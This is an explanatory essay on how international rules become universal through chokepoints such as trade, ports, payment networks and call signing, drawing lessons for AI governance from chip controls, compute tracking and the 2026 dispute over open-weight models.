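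Shavit was more hopeful in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He argued that if governments could inspect specialised chips and track who bought them, they could become highly confident that nobody was using large numbers of those chips for a forbidden training run. No such system exists yet, and it would need the cooperation of chipmakers and of the countries that host the data centres.

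A secret training run is harder to hide the more chips it needs. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A data centre of that size needs a lot of power and is difficult to conceal. If efficiency continued to improve sixfold a year, training a model of the same ability in the same time would take about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two. A slowdown would probably also slow those improvements, and a secret developer would need more chips for experiments, so the number of chips needed might fall more slowly. Even so, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites the longer the agreement lasted.

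## What has closed the gap between adopters and outsiders?

Several rules that began with partial adoption now cover nearly everyone, though rarely through persuasion alone. Usually the adopters controlled something outsiders needed, such as a market, a port or a payment network, and refused it to those who did not comply.

### How the Montreal Protocol became universal

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols, foam and electronics. They also destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so each country had a reason to keep using them while others gave them up. In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and they later agreed to end both.

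Under *Article 16* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, the treaty could take effect only after at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Early members therefore didn't have to bear the cost while most of the market stayed outside. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs, so the treaty could hardly have started without the United States.

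The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting those chemicals to non-members in 1993. Members also banned imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could be exempted from these restrictions if the members found that it was complying with the treaty anyway.

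OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes South Korea as perhaps the most important country that trade restrictions helped bring into the treaty. In 1990 South Korea made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from 36% a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on trade in the chemicals alone might not have mattered much. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty let members consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs, even if the goods contained none. South Korea joined in 1992.

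A year later, the members dropped the idea of banning such goods. Experts had found that CFCs used as solvents left no detectable trace in electronics, and that testing other goods for tiny residues would cost far more than it was worth. The threat may have worked on South Korea even though nobody could have enforced it cheaply. South Korea also had other reasons to join, including public concern and the prospect of technical help.

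In the models of pollution treaties, each new member makes staying outside more attractive. Trade restrictions can reverse this, because each new member then shrinks the market open to outsiders.

The restrictions alone did not attract everyone. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although they had ten extra years to comply. India and China made clear they would join only with adequate financial help. Members then set up a fund, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 countries outside it had only about 120 million people in total. UNEP (2014) reported that all 197 parties had ratified the four amendments adopted up to 1999.

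The OECD could not separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the fund. Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had predicted, which helped. DuPont, a major American CFC producer, announced in 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within five years, given the right incentives. An AI developer that gives up a dangerous ability may have no equally profitable replacement to sell.

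### Cheating inside a universal treaty

In the 1990s, smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still wanted CFCs, developing countries could still make them legally, and smugglers could label new chemicals as recycled. The members of the Montreal Protocol responded by requiring licences to import or export these chemicals.

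A larger violation came to light in 2018. Production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010, and its concentration in the air should then have fallen faster. Instead, by 2013 it was falling more slowly. Researchers calculated global emissions from measurements at 13 remote sites, according to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency. They also used wind data to trace polluted air reaching two stations in eastern Asia back to its source.

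| Average CFC-11 emissions, tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase (2008–2012) | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| During the increase (from 2014) | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| After the discovery (2019) | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Some evidence suggests that manufacturers used the unreported CFC-11 to make insulating foam, which will keep leaking it for years. Still, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) concluded that the world had apparently avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, possibly because scientists reported the problem in time and Chinese industry and government acted on it.

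The factories could falsify their own records, but they did not control the instruments that detected their emissions in the air. Danish tax inspectors get the same advantage from employers' reports. However, researchers could trace only about 60% of the fall in emissions, give or take 30 percentage points, to eastern China, and gaps in monitoring prevented them from locating the rest. An AI training run leaves no comparable evidence in the air, and the nearest equivalents are probably electricity use and chip purchases.

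A lawful exemption may do more lasting damage than this cheating. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because experts in the 1990s expected this use to decline and only 0.5% of the chemicals to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimate that about 3.6% escapes and report that use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If nothing changes, they expect the ozone layer to recover in about 2073 instead of 2066. An exemption that seemed minor at first can become a large gap as an industry changes, as with the compute thresholds in AI laws.

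### A tariff on countries outside the club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used a model to test whether trade penalties could work for greenhouse gases as they had for CFCs. Each club member sets a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, however much carbon went into making it. Customs officers would need to know only where goods came from, which is much easier than finding traces of CFCs.

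Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join the other high-income countries in a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne and a 4% tariff:

| Billions of dollars a year | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from less climate damage | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

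The United States would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside the club than outside it. Without the tariffs, it would be $8.2 billion better off outside. As a member, it would gain $36.7 billion from tariffs on countries that have not joined, but that income would disappear once every country joined. The main reason to stay would then be to avoid the other members' tariffs.

The full model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which considers only its own national income. With no tariff, none joined at any carbon price. At a price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation, and at a price of $50, a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them.

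When the club's target carbon price was $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50. Most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining, and because so few had joined, the tariff applied to little of the outsiders' trade. A strict safety standard backed by a weak penalty could fail in the same way.

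The European Union joined in 83% of the 40 combinations of carbon price and tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Regions with the most carbon-intensive economies, whose participation matters most to a climate treaty, tended to stay out because joining would cost them more.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, which is a large assumption for countries the size of China or India. The G7 launched a Climate Club in 2022, but without penalty tariffs, so it did not test his prediction.

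A less demanding climate club might be easier to start. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models one in which the United States and the EU form a first tier, and other countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. The first tier then has an extra reason to cut its own emissions, because other countries must partly match its cuts. In the model, global emissions cuts are four and a half times as large as they would be with no coordination.

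### Inspecting ships in port

A shipowner can choose which country registers a ship, and some countries attracted owners by charging little and enforcing rules loosely. But most ships have to visit ports in countries with stricter standards. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious faults. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's seas.

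Inspectors give ships from countries that have not ratified a safety treaty "no more favourable treatment" than ships from countries that have. An owner therefore gains little by registering a ship with an outsider if the ship must call at an adopter's port.

Inspecting every ship thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so the Paris authorities select ships by risk. They consider a ship's age and type, and the records of its operator and its flag (the country that registered it). They also publish white, grey and black lists of flags. A ship with a poor flag can expect more inspections, and can be banned from the region's ports if it is detained repeatedly. Shipowners therefore lose more time under a poor flag, which gives even registries that compete for foreign owners a reason to enforce standards. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest such registries, have been on the white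 list for years.

The system has little effect on ships that can avoid strict ports. Hundreds of ageing tankers, often called the shadow fleet, carry oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran, to buyers who still accept it. Many change flags often, and some claim the flag of a country that never registered them.

### Making crypto firms check one another

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, extended one of its banking rules to cryptocurrency firms in 2019. Under this "travel rule", a firm that sends a customer's money must tell the receiving firm who the sender and recipient are. It must also check the other firm before dealing with it, so an outsider can lose business with every adopter.

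In its June 2025 update, FATF counted 85 jurisdictions that had passed the rule into law, out of 117 that answered its survey and did not prohibit such firms. Including those still passing a law, the total was 99. The year before, FATF had counted 65 that had passed it, though fewer jurisdictions had answered. Many jurisdictions with the law had yet to take action against a firm for breaking it.

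Under partial adoption, a firm that follows the rule may find that a foreign counterpart has no system for receiving the data and no legal duty to protect it. The firm may lose the customer to a less careful competitor if it refuses the transfer, but making the transfer gives the foreign firm less reason to change. The pressure on outsiders grows only as more of their usual counterparts adopt the rule.

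Customers can also keep cryptocurrency in a wallet they control themselves. The sending firm can ask its customer whose wallet it is, but no firm at the other end can confirm the answer. An open-weight model run on a private computer leaves a similar gap in AI rules, because there is no provider to ask.

### Telephone signatures that get lost

American efforts to stop callers from displaying false numbers have been less successful. A 2019 law led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require telephone companies to sign calls digitally. The signature shows which company vouches for the call and how much it knows about the caller. Large companies had to start by mid-2021 and smaller ones later. Companies must also refuse calls from any provider missing from an FCC database.

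Yet in 2024 only about 40% of calls between telephone companies arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software and publishes monthly counts. Many signatures are lost on the way. They travel only over internet-based networks, so a single company with older switching equipment can strip the signature from a correctly signed call. If a call crosses three connections and each has a 75% chance of preserving the signature, 42% of signatures arrive.

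Web browsers could reject unlogged website certificates because nearly all honest sites had logged theirs, but a telephone company that rejected every unsigned call would block many honest calls that had lost their signatures on older equipment. A signature also doesn't prove that a call is honest, since companies sign unwanted automated calls too. In April 2025 the FCC proposed to end the exemption for older equipment, which would address the lost signatures but not the unwanted calls that are signed.

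### What the successful cases have in common

Three conditions seem to matter: most actors need access to a chokepoint, compliance is easy to check, and the gatekeeper has a reason to refuse those who don't comply.

| Regime | What outsiders need | What the gatekeeper checks | Why it would refuse | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade with members | Country of origin and type of product | A treaty duty, and protection from untaxed or unregulated competitors | Smuggling, secret production and raw materials |
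| Port inspections | Access to ports | The ship, chosen by risk | An unsafe ship could pollute its coast | Ships that use other ports |
| Crypto travel rule | Transfers with other firms | The other firm and its customer data | The firm's own regulator could punish it | Private wallets and weak enforcement |
| Signed telephone calls | Connection to other networks | A database entry and a signature | A legal duty, though carrying calls earns money | Old equipment and signed nuisance calls |

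Some gatekeepers have more reason to refuse than others. A port authority bears some of the damage if an unsafe ship sinks nearby, whereas a telephone company may earn money from the calls it is supposed to refuse. Where refusing would lose the gatekeeper business, somebody probably has to check that it does refuse.

### Possible chokepoints for AI

The EU already has power over foreign developers that want access to its large market. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed a broader system in which an international body would certify countries instead of individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from those countries.

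Certifying countries would save each importer from inspecting every foreign developer. The import ban would be harder to enforce, because a car designed with help from an uncertified model may look the same as any other, just as electronics bore no trace of the CFCs used to clean them. A uniform tariff like Nordhaus's would avoid this problem, but it would also punish exporters that had never used AI.

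Banking has a looser arrangement, in which the Basel Committee sets international standards, national supervisors apply them, and countries recognise one another's supervision (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). Mehta proposes that bodies such as the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same for AI. The arrangement depends on supervisors with real authority, but in the United States neither the agency that runs export controls nor the government's AI testing centre has a mandate to demand reports of AI incidents.

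Chips may be the narrowest chokepoint. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones and Taiwan's TSMC makes them. Gomes proposes building controls into the chips. Each chip would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size and would have to renew a licence periodically. It could check its licence offline, and if it missed a renewal, it would lose some of its abilities instead of shutting down at once.

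Most existing chips cannot do this, and chipmakers have little commercial reason to restrict their customers. Gomes suggests easing export controls for manufacturers that build in the safeguards, so that they could sell in more markets.

Cloud companies could act sooner, since they know their customers and can measure how much computation each uses. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions, the areas where cloud companies run data centres, in only 39 countries. Regions in 30 of those countries offered the graphics processors that AI needs. But the largest developers can build their own data centres, and a small open-weight model can run without the cloud.

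Governments can also refuse to buy from companies that don't comply. The new American policy on synthetic DNA does this through research funding. Checking compliance takes fairly little effort, because suppliers can submit evidence with their bids. This would affect companies that want public contracts, but not a foreign developer that gives its model away.

Insurers have a better reason to check compliance than many other gatekeepers because their own money is at stake. In shipping, a group of mutual insurers covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and many ports require proof of cover. A law could similarly require AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause. But insurers have little past data for pricing such harm, and they would charge only for losses up to the policy limit. A developer with good cover for ordinary accidents could still be uninsured for most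 of the cost of a catastrophe.

### Is it enough to control new chips?

Gomes argues that a rule can work without covering every chip. If all new AI chips had the controls, the share without them would shrink as the total grew and old chips wore out. He compares this to the phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol, which also allowed years of transition.

The share of the world's AI computing capacity that comes from chips without the controls could fall quickly. Suppose total capacity doubles every year, every new chip has the controls, and a fifth of the old chips go out of use each year. After three years, the old chips would provide only about 6% of capacity, so a rule meant to record most AI training would have good coverage.

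About half of the old chips would still work, however, and better algorithms would let them do more. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, after three years those chips could do work that would have required about 110 times the entire original stock at the start. Old AI chips might therefore become more dangerous with age, unlike the CFCs in an old refrigerator. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, the number of uncontrolled chips matters more than their share of the total.

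Governments could narrow this gap by registering and inspecting large groups of old chips, which Gomes also recommends. That would be practical for big data centres but much harder for a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. The scheme would also have to include Chinese manufacturers, or new uncontrolled chips would keep entering the market.

### The price of using a chokepoint

Penalties on whole countries also affect people who have broken no rule. A careful university in an uncertified country could lose access to chips because its government refused to cooperate. Gomes worries especially about poorer countries. Many of them cannot train advanced models and instead rely on open-weight ones, which they can adapt and run themselves. Restrictions could make these countries more dependent on a few foreign companies and drive other users to services nobody supervises.

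Gatekeepers can also misuse their power. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use controls in chips to watch legitimate research, protect favoured companies or cut off political opponents. Even a friendly country might not want to buy chips that another government could switch off. He proposes requiring several parties to approve any such action, recording it in tamper-evident logs for independent auditors, and letting the powers expire unless legislators renew them. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they could slow the response to a real emergency.

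The fear of losing access gives outsiders a reason to build their own supply. Suppose that obeying the rules would cost a country $10 billion a year, while making its own chips would cost $30 billion a year more than buying them. If the country trusts the supplier, complying is cheaper. But if it sees a 10% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $300 billion, the expected cost of relying on the supplier rises to $40 billion a year, and building is cheaper. A gatekeeper that uses a safety rule for trade disputes or military rivalry may therefore weaken the chokepoint that the rule depends on.

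This danger was smaller with CFCs, because the remaining non-members were small and had access to substitutes. China, by contrast, has a large market of its own and has faced American chip controls for years. Despite those controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model it said rivalled leading closed ones. Gomes takes this as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent capable models from appearing elsewhere. The release doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since DeepSeek might have done more with better chips.

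### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models through distillation. Technology companies responded with an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models.

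Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised an open letter signed by 235 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back. The signatories argued that outsiders can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and warned that relying on a few closed models would create "a small number of single points of failure". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

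Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because those likely to misuse the models are mostly not legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that this restriction would protect companies like his from competition without reducing the danger.

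Companies on both sides of the argument have a commercial interest, so that interest does not settle it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them servers.

Amodei's reasoning seems right about a ban on business use specifically. Such a ban would stop businesses from running open-weight models on cloud servers, which is some of the easiest open-weight use to supervise, but attackers would still have the files they had already downloaded.

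Amodei instead wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, where someone might make a dangerous virus far faster than others could develop and distribute a vaccine. He thinks tests should settle how risky a model is, and points to research on training methods that might make open models safer.

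These measures would rely on different gatekeepers. Chip controls depend on a few manufacturers and customs services. A developer that keeps its weights private can look for customers who collect its model's answers in bulk and close their accounts, though they may return through resellers. Testing has no equivalent gatekeeper when a foreign laboratory releases its weights for free. Cloud companies and model-sharing sites could refuse to host untested models, which would keep those models from most ordinary users, but anyone could still share the files directly.

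Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible. As with a slowdown, however, China might want something in return, and his chip policy would rule out one obvious offer, access to advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol's members offered India and China money and extra time, and also threatened them with lost trade.
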